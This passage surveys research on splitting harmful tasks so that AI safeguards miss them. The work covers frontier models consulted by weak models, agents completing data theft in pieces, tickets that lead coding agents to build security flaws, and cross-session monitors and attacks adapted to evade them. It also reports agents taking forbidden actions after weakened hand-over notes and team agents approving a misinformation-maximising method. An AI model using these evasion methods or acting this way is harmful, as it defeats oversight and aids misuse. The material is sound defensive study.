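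The main experiment used two collections of computer security tasks that a program can grade without judgement. CyBench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, in which the solver must find one exact answer. BountyBench uses real software with known flaws, and an attack counts only if it works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one. Each collection provided 43 usable tasks.

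Every task went through up to four settings. In the first, the frontier model received the complete task with only its provider's ordinary safeguards in place. If it failed, the task was too hard for it, so consulting it was unlikely to help. On CyBench, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 tasks in this setting and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25.

In the second setting, the researchers gave the same model the same task, with strict instructions not to help with attacks. They kept only the tasks it explicitly refused, because if the model had been willing to do a task under these instructions, a later success through consultation would not have bypassed a refusal. Every question in the consultations came with the same instructions, so the frontier model was under one policy throughout.

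The third setting tested the weak model with the full harness it would have later, but without a consultant. The harness is software that keeps notes, runs commands and helps the model recover from errors. A good harness can make a weak model much more capable, so if the researchers had added it together with the consultant, they would have attributed the harness's gains to the frontier model.

The fourth setting switched on the consultant and changed nothing else. Writing S = 1 if a model solves a task in any of three attempts and S = 0 if it doesn't, a task became a candidate for uplift when

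S_raw = 1, S_aligned = 0 (with an explicit refusal), S_harness = 0

and the uplift was the share of candidates that the weak model then solved with the consultant's help. Russinovich and colleagues fixed the list of candidates before they allowed any consultation, which prevented them from choosing the tasks that happened to turn out well.

The table shows how many candidates each of four weak models solved. The number of candidates differs between models because each failed a different set of tasks when working alone.

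| Directing model | CyBench, with GPT-5.5 | CyBench, with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Gemma-4-31B solved more than half of its CyBench candidates with either consultant, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B solved few. The weak model has to identify what it is missing, ask for it and fit the answer into the rest of the work, and a better consultant does not supply these skills. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Muse-Glimmer-30B is about as large as Gemma-4-31B but solved none of its 35 BountyBench candidates. On one task it failed all three attempts despite consulting Opus 66 times in total, while Gemma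 succeeded with three consultations.

The models' performance without help also did not predict how well they would use it. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks with the harness alone. With GPT-5.5 as consultant, Gemma solved three more tasks, while Qwen solved no more.

These numbers are small. If 8 of 14 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Nor is 7 of 9 proof that Opus was the better consultant, because its candidates were a different set of tasks. On the tasks both consultants shared, they did about equally well with several of the weak models.

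The weak model may have solved some tasks with the consultant only because it got more attempts. A task becomes a candidate when the weak model fails it three times, and the model then gets three more attempts with the consultant. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time, and would then have a 49% chance of solving it in three more attempts without the consultant. The experiment didn't include a second round without the consultant, which would have shown how often this happened. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the result, since Muse and Gemma-4-12B also got extra attempts and gained little from them on most of the tests. But Gemma-4-31B was the stronger model and may have had more near misses, so luck could explain some of its eight recovered tasks.

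Perhaps the most important limitation is that the models refused only after the researchers added stricter instructions. By design, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 had already solved every candidate task in the first setting, under the provider's normal safeguards, so a real attacker could have asked for these solutions directly. Russinovich and colleagues regard the instructions as a measuring instrument, and they work well for that purpose because they clearly separate what the model can do from what it will do. The experiment then measures how much of what the model refuses to do can still be obtained through permitted answers. It does not measure how much attackers gained from these two services as people actually used them.

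### The weapons-related test

The same paper includes a test on eight tasks related to biological weapons. No program can grade such tasks, so an AI judge scored written answers from 0 to 100 against criteria a human specialist had developed. Each task had five versions, and the researchers ran each version five times. The providers' filters often block such requests, so the researchers could not establish what the frontier models would have done without safeguards.

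Gemma-4-31B scored an average of 62.3 when it answered directly, 75.3 with the harness but no consultant, and 83.1 with either GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3 as the consultant. The harness therefore added 13 points and the frontier model another 7.8, for a total rise of 20.8.

Even that division is a little uncertain, because the harness also gave Gemma information about the scoring criteria that it lacked when it answered directly. Some of the 13 points may come from that information. The 7.8 points don't have this problem, because Gemma had the same information with and without the consultant.

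The frontier model's contribution also varied by task. On one of the eight tasks it made practically no difference, while the largest gain was about 14 points with GPT-5.5 and 15 with Grok-4.3. The gains tended to be smaller where OpenAI's filters blocked more of the consultations, so the filters seem to have helped somewhat even though each checked only one fragment.

Grok-4.3 was both the judge and one of the consultants, and models sometimes rate their own work more highly. The two consultants' equal averages suggest that any such bias was not large, although Gemma wrote the final answers in both cases, which may have hidden any difference in style. By the specialist's criteria, text that scores 83 is more complete and coherent than text that scores 62. The scores don't measure whether the text would make anyone more likely to succeed in a laboratory, and Russinovich and colleagues warn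 against reading them that way.

Three quarters of the final score did not depend on splitting the task. The open-weight model scored 62.3 without any help, so anyone who could run it and remove its refusals could reach that score. GPT-5.5 scored approximately zero when asked directly, because it refused.

### Agents that carry out whole jobs

Most of these tests end with an answer or a piece of code. When agents do the work, the pieces of a harmful job may instead combine in the system where the agents act. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, ICML 2026) introduces DecompBench, a collection of 253 such jobs set in a simulated workplace with a database, cloud storage, a messaging system and other services. The jobs include data theft, financial crime and tampering with records.

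The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then in pieces. GPT-4o split each task into six pieces on average. The researchers cleared the conversation after each piece but kept the agent's changes to the workplace.

Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks came in pieces, they refused at least one piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks, and their rate of complete success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32%.

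Kothamasu and colleagues found that, for every agent, mistakes accounted for at least two thirds of the split tasks that did not fully succeed, and refusals accounted for the rest. This suggests that agents that make fewer mistakes should complete more split tasks, even with the same safeguards. The study's results don clearly support this, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the cheaper GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the agents' logs, the researchers attributed this to overthinking.

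The grading is more solid than in most of the other studies. About three quarters of the checks were simple and rule-based, such as checking whether a particular row had appeared in the database. An AI grader did the rest, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150, although the human was one of the researchers.

It's unclear how much of the large rise in success came from fewer refusals and how much from easier work, so the rise can't be read as misuse uplift. A piece of a task is less likely to provoke a refusal than the whole, but it is also easier to carry out. To check difficulty, the researchers gave the whole tasks to an unguarded version of Llama-3.1-8B. It refused nothing but completed none of them, which shows that the tasks were too hard for a weak model in one go. The researchers did not run this check on the split tasks, and a weak model might manage some of those when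 someone else has broken them into simple steps.

Splitting alone doesn't explain the result either. In many tasks, no division would have made every piece look innocent, and GPT-4o also concealed some of the harmful details. Three safety filters that saw the pieces one at a time judged about 97% of them harmless, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. The tasks may not be typical of harmful work, though, because the researchers designed all 253 so that someone could split them. It is unknown how many of the jobs that real criminals want done could be split so easily.

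### From test scores to crimes

Experts divided up the tasks in *Magnet*, so its success rates describe attackers who already understand the job and may need less help than most. The studies by Brown and colleagues and by Russinovich and colleagues are more informative about unskilled attackers, because the weak model found the pieces itself, though it used software and instructions that researchers had written. In the hardest tests, several of the weak models barely benefited.

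No study described here compared people working with a frontier model to people working without one. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak, unguarded model can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert. A person can search the web, ask a friend or try something out over several weeks, which would reduce the advantage of having a frontier model. But a person may also see more quickly than a small model which question to ask next, and so gain more from the frontier model.

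For a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with law enforcement and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. They gave 14 models a fixed series of 12 requests for each scenario and graded 20,088 responses on two scales. One scale measured whether a response contained usable material, and the other whether it offered more than a web search would, as estimated by the experts.

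On the first scale, 88.5% of the responses were refusals or contained only generic information. On the second, 67.5% were refusals or no better than basic search results, and 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or more advanced. Among models with their safeguards removed, this last figure was 22.5%.

Requests with an innocent-sounding purpose drew considerably more help than requests that mentioned a crime. Mai and colleagues attribute this to decomposition, but both versions divided the crime into the same stages and asked for the same information. They differed in the stated purpose, so the comparison measures the effect of disguise more than the effect of splitting. All 12 requests were also made in one conversation, so the model could see the earlier exchanges. Given the results in *Magnet*, separate sessions might have drawn out more help.

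The study could also underestimate a determined criminal for other reasons. The requests were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model's answers, and the researchers used only simple jailbreaks. When judging usable material, the AI grader also agreed less with the human experts than the experts did with one another (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the 88.5% figure would have to be far off if these models readily plan frauds.

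The study's findings are compatible with those of the more alarming experiments. Brown and colleagues discarded about 99% of their questions to find the ones where a frontier model could make a difference, and Russinovich and colleagues counted success only on tasks that the weak model had failed. Rates of 50% or more on tasks selected this way can be consistent with little extra help for the average fraudster, who may need nothing that is hard to find. Learning which situation is more common would require knowing what criminals ask for and what they do with the answers. Mai and colleagues point out that available incident reports rarely specify which models the criminals used or how the safeguards performed.

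## Experiments on groups of agents working on shared code or shared tasks

In most of the experiments so far, an outsider collected the pieces and combined them where the defender couldn't see. When agents work on a shared codebase, the pieces end up in that codebase, which the defender owns. As *Magnet* points out, a reviewer can then judge all the changes together, which removes the main obstacle in the formal arguments. But it may be that nobody looks at the whole, or that a reviewer looks and does not recognise the danger.

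### Three tickets and a security flaw

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether an insider could get coding agents to build a security flaw through routine work. Software teams often assign work through tickets, which are short descriptions of a feature to add or a fault to fix. The attacker writes tickets but no code, and never mentions a harmful purpose. The benchmark contains 199 sets of three tickets for ten web applications. In each set, the application becomes exploitable only after the agents complete the third ticket.

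Nine coding agents received the tickets one at a time, each in a new session, though they could read the code that earlier tickets had produced. A program then started the finished application and tried the attack, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. The researchers repeated 100 successful attacks by hand, and all of them worked. The share of ticket sets that produced an exploitable application ranged from 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9% for GPT 5.3. The agents refused only twice in the experiment.

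The researchers also gave four of the models each complete change in a single request. The two Claude models mostly refused and the two GPT models mostly wrote a safer version, so between 0% and 20.4% of the results were exploitable. Splitting the changes into smaller tasks may not explain the whole difference. The paper describes the single requests as ordinary tickets that did not ask for a flaw, but in some of the refusals it quotes, the model objects that the request does ask for one. If the single requests made the flaw more obvious, part of the difference comes from their wording.

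Keeping all three tickets in one session reduced exploitable results less than one might expect from *Magnet*, so an agent that remembers every ticket can evidently still miss how they combine. The share of exploitable results fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT 5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT 5.4, and hardly at all for the Gemini and Kimi agents. Steinberg and Gal put the effect at about half the gap between split and single requests, but their figures for the first four models give between 4% and 35% of that gap.

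AI reviewers always saw the combined change from all three tickets. Ten commercial reviewers, asked to act like a senior engineer doing a normal review, approved 24.8% of the exploitable changes on average. When they could also search the whole codebase, they approved 16.4%. The researchers then told five reviewers, including the small open-weight model Gemma-4-E4B, to look for a way to attack the application. The table shows the percentage of exploitable changes each one approved.

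| Reviewer | Normal review of the combined change | Normal review with the whole codebase | Combined change, told to look for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6 | 13.1 | 17.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8 | 70.9 | 11.6 |

Seeing the whole codebase therefore helps reviewers, but knowing what to look for helps them more. Gemma, however, did worse with the whole codebase, perhaps because the extra material distracted it from the change.

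With the attack instructions, Gemma also flagged 28 of 608 real changes that popular open-source projects had accepted, a false-positive rate of 4.6%. A company that merges 500 changes a month would get about 23 false alarms, which one engineer could probably check. At the same rate, a provider that monitors millions of sessions would get too many false alarms to check by hand.

Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate ticket sets and kept the half that met their criteria, so none of these percentages is a base rate for ordinary software work. They developed the attacks against reviewers with normal instructions, and an attacker who expected a more suspicious reviewer might write different tickets. The study also doesn't measure misuse uplift. Whoever designs the tickets must already understand the flaw and could perhaps have written the code themselves, although a routine ticket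 may attract less attention than an insider's own code.

### Teams that do worse than a single agent

Teams of agents can also produce harmful results when nobody has written a malicious ticket. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for business advice in situations modelled on US federal enforcement cases, and two asked for software. In every task, a business goal conflicted with safety or ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but scored lower on ethics, by 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale for the advice and by about 0.15 for each piece of software.

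An AI graded the advice. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals and found the same pattern, with averages of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference.

The transcripts suggest that the ethical constraint was neglected when the work was divided. An agent assigned to financial projections produced them without considering whether the plan was acceptable. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them and later stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent devised a news recommendation method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the first agent's without mentioning the conflict.

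With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared for the business advice and one of the software tasks. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap in GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini teams struggled to send emails in the right format. These results left some hope that better training of individual models would solve the problem.

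*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes that less likely. It returned to the software task on which Opus 4.5 had done well. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average, which is impossible. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the required 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to prioritize.

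In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and eight coders built one each. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, or 16 to 17 more missed patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos teams' programs missed most of the cases, which is hard to defend even though a lower safety score is not always worse, since a program that treated everyone would score perfectly.

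The models ranked differently on the second task, a news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents. A coder could finish its own module without running the whole program, and some agents that saw the harm left it for another agent to fix. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. Even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers only observed them. The model that recorded them also had access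 to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it recorded.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any module, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. A review can create confidence without adding information. *EAIR* (2026), a classification of risks in companies' agent systems, gives the example of three departments that each approve a purchase based on the same dashboard, with the approvals then recorded as if they were independent.

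### Warnings that lose their force

Agents in a team usually have only the information that others give them. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve other agents, a coordinating agent asked a coding agent to build a contract-review tool but left out the name of the field that would contain the contract. The coding agent guessed other names, so the tool never read the contract.

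A warning can also reach the next agent and still have no effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a first agent correctly found that work had to stop until someone gave approval. A model then wrote a hand-over note, and another agent, without access to the full policy, chose an action based on the note. This last agent never took a forbidden action when the note kept the requirement to stop intact, but did so in 60.8% of runs when the conditions encouraged the note's writer to leave the approval for someone else to deal with.

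The researchers also repaired some of the damaged notes. Restoring the full description of the obstacle cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, restoring the label saying that work must stop was enough, but restoring only the fact that an approval was missing left the rate at 73.4%. The last agent could know about the missing approval and still treat it as a detail to sort out later.

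These percentages come from conditions designed to weaken the notes, and the last agent worked under a rule that caveats alone did not block an action. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found that a related error was much rarer in summaries that agents wrote for their own successors. Two open-weight models included an approval that nobody had given in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries. The true rates may be higher, because only summaries flagged by a set of rules were checked. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

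Coordination failures show a similar contrast between constructed tasks and real work. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for code changes that work separately but break when combined. On tasks built to provoke this failure, it occurred in 97% of runs. On 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, it occurred in one of 834 runs. The real changes had already passed review, which may have removed most conflicts, so the failure rate for unsupervised agents could be anywhere between these extremes.

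Many coordination failures lead only to unfinished work. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate for one agent doing the work of both.

The evidence that acceptable pieces of work add up to unintended harm is therefore limited. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that models carried out harmful tasks more often inside multi-agent frameworks than alone, even though the user's instructions were harmless. But the two most detailed studies share several authors, rely mainly on Claude models and use tasks with a built-in conflict. None of the experiments shows how often such harm occurs in companies that use teams of agents.

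### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

When agents fail at a shared task, a company will want to know which one to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify that agent from logs. The researchers collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and annotators labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

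The correct answer was the "decisive error", which depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the actual run, and τᵢ the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. Step i qualifies if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵢ) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the answer. The annotators had to name one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

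The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, and a model can name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, on the logs of hand-built systems, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%.

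Accuracy has since improved. *DoVer* (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24% just by refining the prompt. With Claude Opus 5, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 55.2% step accuracy and 71.2% agent accuracy on logs from automatically generated teams, but only 29.3% step accuracy on logs from hand-built teams. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites a benchmark on which complete execution logs improved results by up to 76% over partial logs.

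If the labelled steps tend to fall in the same part of the log, a method could score well just by guessing the position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore counts only the improvement over a method that uses position alone.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids the annotators' guesswork. *ReCast* (2026) explains that it was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models have almost solved the single-agent cases, so it tests only on cases with several agents. But because one inserted error was enough to cause each failure, the dataset is a poor test for harm that arises from several acceptable steps. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in this dataset, some cases have more than one acceptable answer.

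In the leaked customer records example, correcting either the first agent's copying or the second agent's publishing would have prevented the leak, so both steps qualify as decisive errors. The benchmark selects the earliest, which puts the blame on the agent that copied the records, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that this choice is a convention.

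*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Here that would be the publication, since until then the second agent could still have left the records out. Blame for the same leak therefore falls on different agents under the two definitions, and studying the log further would not settle which definition is right. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes the same structure with two polluting factories, either of which could have saved the fish by not polluting, though whether both are morally responsible is a separate question.

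Sometimes no step qualifies as a decisive error. If a third agent had independently emailed the same records to a stranger, correcting any one of the three steps would still have left the records exposed. *DoVer* describes another difficulty, which is that one session can contain several attempts at a task, each failing because of a different error.

Some of the sepsis runs went wrong because nobody tested the finished program, and a log has no entry for a test that wasn't run. An annotator could blame the manager for not assigning the test, or any of the eight coders for not running it anyway. The remedy that worked best in that study did not require deciding who was at fault, because it made one agent responsible for the whole program before the work began.

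## Experiments on monitors that follow one user across sessions

When a user gathers answers from many separate sessions, there is no shared codebase to inspect, so a provider has to piece together the overall task from its own records. Researchers have built several monitors that attempt this, and they differ mainly in how much of the user's history they keep.

### Rereading everything

The simplest approach is to keep the user's whole history. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor that does this in 2025, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared it with other designs. Whenever the user sends a message or a software tool returns a result, a model rereads all the messages and results so far and estimates the probability that they are malicious as a whole. If the prize fraudster asked for a letterhead, the monitor would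 assess that request together with the earlier one for a letter about a fee.

Chen and colleagues also built a dataset, DecomposedHarm, whose agent tasks include 582 harmful jobs and 583 harmless ones. Each job is a series of requests, and the harmful jobs take between three and thirteen, with a median of seven.

Pramod and colleagues turned these requests into complete transcripts by having Gemma 4, an open-weight model, play the agent and simulate its tools. They made two versions of each harmful job, one harder to recognise. They then scored monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

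A monitor that looked at each of the agent's messages separately had an AUC of 0.90, and a sequential monitor had 0.96. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, the first caught 78% of the harmful runs and the second 96%. Pramod and colleagues also tried nine instructions that Chen and colleagues had written for their monitor. Five of them caught between 93% and 95% of the harmful runs under the same limit. The other four could not meet the limit because they gave the highest possible suspicion score to too many harmless runs.

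The monitor without memory reached an AUC of 0.90, which suggests that many pieces of the tasks did not look innocent. If every piece had looked innocent, it should have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 labelled the transcripts and found that in 636 of 1,059 harmful runs, the agent had committed to something concretely harmful before it reached the final goal. Detecting harm in this experiment is therefore probably easier than detecting it in a task divided so well that every piece looks innocent.

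Rereading also becomes expensive as a conversation grows. Thirty messages of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) add up to 3,000 tokens. A monitor that starts again from the beginning after every message has to process

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 46,500 tokens

For 60 messages the total is 183,000, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the work. In practice the increase is usually smaller, because monitors don't have to run after every message. A small model can also monitor fairly well. In the same study, a model with 2 billion parameters caught 88% of the harmful runs in the easier version, compared with 97% for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

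Each of these transcripts is a single conversation. A provider could apply the same idea to a whole account by joining all its sessions into one long log. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested a monitor that reads such a log from start to finish. The test set, CSTM-Bench, contains 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, each a series of sessions with an agent that has a defined role, such as customer support. Half of the harmless scenarios were designed to resemble attacks. Not all the attacks are decomposition attacks by a single user, so the results are only partly relevant to that problem.

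The monitor with the full log caught 23 of the 26 attacks, while one that judged each session separately caught all 26. No log filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so truncation did not cause the first monitor's misses. Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless messages obscured the signs of an attack. However, the per-session monitor also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios, compared with 7 for the full-log monitor, and this greater tendency to raise an alarm probably accounts for some of its higher recall.

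### Keeping the most suspicious requests

If harmless messages distract the monitor, discarding most of them may help. Brown and colleagues proposed a defence in 2025 that does this. A small classifier scores every request for how harmful it looks, and the system keeps a buffer of the user's 30 highest-scoring requests across all sessions. When a new request arrives, a second model, the judge, processes the buffer from the most to the least suspicious entry and classifies the user as harmful or not. If the user is classified as harmful, the system refuses all their further requests.

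The researchers also tried keeping the most recent requests, but there was room for fewer than 100, so an active user's older requests soon dropped out. The buffer, by contrast, can keep a suspicious request from months ago.

To test the buffer, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The harmful users' histories included pieces of questions that frontier models refuse, while the harmless users' histories contained only pieces of WMDP questions, which the models answer. Both groups asked about the same dangerous subjects, so the judge could not succeed by flagging everyone who mentioned a virus.

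With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama-Guard-3-8B, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The first number in each pair measures how well the judge ranks requests and the second how well it ranks users, so the two are not exactly comparable. But the difference between the judges suggests that a buffer is most useful to a model that can work out how the entries fit together. Even at 0.86, the judge would rank a harmless user as more suspicious than a harmful one about one time in seven.

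The buffer can't be much better than the classifier that fills it. Without special training, that classifier had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces of split questions, barely better than chance. Training it on examples of the same attack it would face raised the AUC to 0.76, but a real provider might not have such examples. A piece that looks ordinary may still never enter the buffer. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker who adapted to the defence could significantly raise the false-positive rate of every classifier they tried.

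Azarafrooz's preferred design is a similar buffer with up to 50 entries. After the first round of tests, a second model adapted the attacks to get past the per-session monitor, and all three monitors were tested on the new versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout.

| Monitor | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
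| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The monitor with the buffer did best on the adapted attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. The monitors also missed different attacks. Of the 12 adapted attacks that the per-session monitor missed, the monitor with the full log caught five, but it missed six that the per-session monitor caught. Together, the three monitors caught 21 of the 26 adapted attacks.

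The buffer may have helped for some reason other than leaving things out. The original attack scenarios contain between 22 and 40 messages, so a buffer of 50 entries could have held any one of them in full if each entry held one message. The judge also received different instructions with the buffer and read its contents in order of rank instead of date, and either change could have improved the result. Azarafrooz describes the numbers as directional only because, with so few scenarios, the margins of error are wider than most of the differences.

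Even a short buffer can take substantial computation to read. Model services can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of a text stays the same, as it does when new messages are added to the end of a conversation. A ranked buffer changes whenever a new entry moves up the list. In Azarafrooz's test, on average only 44% of the buffer kept its place from one reading to the next, and the model had to process the rest again.

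### Keeping a list of what the user has obtained

In a well-divided task, a piece may look suspicious only after the user has obtained the others. *Magnet* therefore proposes a detector that tracks the capabilities a user has obtained, instead of deciding which messages to keep. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's answers, but not the user's requests, and marks which of these capabilities the user obtained.

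For the prize fraud, an expert might list four capabilities, and three sessions might produce these marks:

| | Prize letter | Letterhead | Address list | Payment page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Session 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Session 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Whole account | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last row has a "yes" wherever at least one session does. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the rows for the sessions, the row for the account is

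V = v₁ OR v₂ OR v₃

The second prize letter adds no new capability, and neither would any number of sessions about cooking. The account now has three of the four capabilities. A detector with a threshold of 75% would flag it, but one that required all four would not yet. A person reviewing the flag can see which capabilities the user has and which are missing.

The researchers compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios, using the same model and the same expert lists for all three. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, and a per-session monitor caught 44.6%. The third monitor, modelled on CSTM-Bench's buffer, kept only the 20 messages in the user's history that were most similar to known kinds of attack, and it caught 72.0%.

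The published percentages are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which the three monitors caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any memory across sessions. Magnet caught five more attacks than the monitor with the compressed history, a difference that could easily be chance.

The same percentages imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. Even at that rate, most alarms would be false at a provider with few malicious users. The researchers drew the harmless scenarios from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Few of them probably came from people such as fraud investigators, who may need every item on a list for honest work. Such users would be the hardest to tell from criminals using Magnet.

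Another difficulty is that the marks are permanent. Suppose the model wrongly records a particular capability in one harmless session out of every 1,000. After 1,000 sessions, the chance that the account carries this mark is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the errors are independent. A business account that serves thousands of customers would have an additional problem, because Magnet would merge capabilities that unrelated people had obtained. In the researchers' own test, adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the three monitors, but this doesn't show what would happen over years of heavy use. A provider could let old marks expire, though it would then miss some slow attacks.

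Magnet also finds only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. The researchers compare this to antivirus signatures, which work well on known threats but don't generalise to new ones. The attacks in their experiments covered phishing and an incendiary weapon, so the results may not carry over to subjects where the necessary parts are harder to list. They also assume that the attacker uses a single account and doesn't adapt to being monitored.

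One test used a simulated attacker who had adapted to the compressed history. At the strongest setting, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The results were erratic, though, and at one of the milder settings the compressed history did better than Magnet, with 71% against 62%.

This test and Azarafrooz's have the same weakness. In both, the preferred design faced attacks adapted to a different design. Azarafrooz's buffer came out ahead against attacks adapted to a per-session monitor, and Magnet mostly came out ahead against attacks adapted to a compressed history. How well either would do against attacks adapted to it remains unknown.

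### Intent or capability

The two papers also disagree about what a monitor should look for. Azarafrooz wants it to read the user's requests and recognise an attack from the intention behind them, before the agent has acted. The argument is that a goal G leads to requests R, the requests to actions A, and the actions to entries L in a log. If each stage depends on the goal only through the stage before it, then

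I(G; R) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L)

where I(G; X) is the amount of information that X contains about the goal. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Information about the goal can get lost on the way from one stage to the next, but none can appear. Requests should therefore be the best place to look.

*Magnet* takes nearly the opposite view. A user can easily give an innocent reason for requesting a letterhead, but the stated reason doesn't change what the user receives. The paper still recommends tracking intent, but separately from capability, so that a convincing story undermines only one of the two signals.

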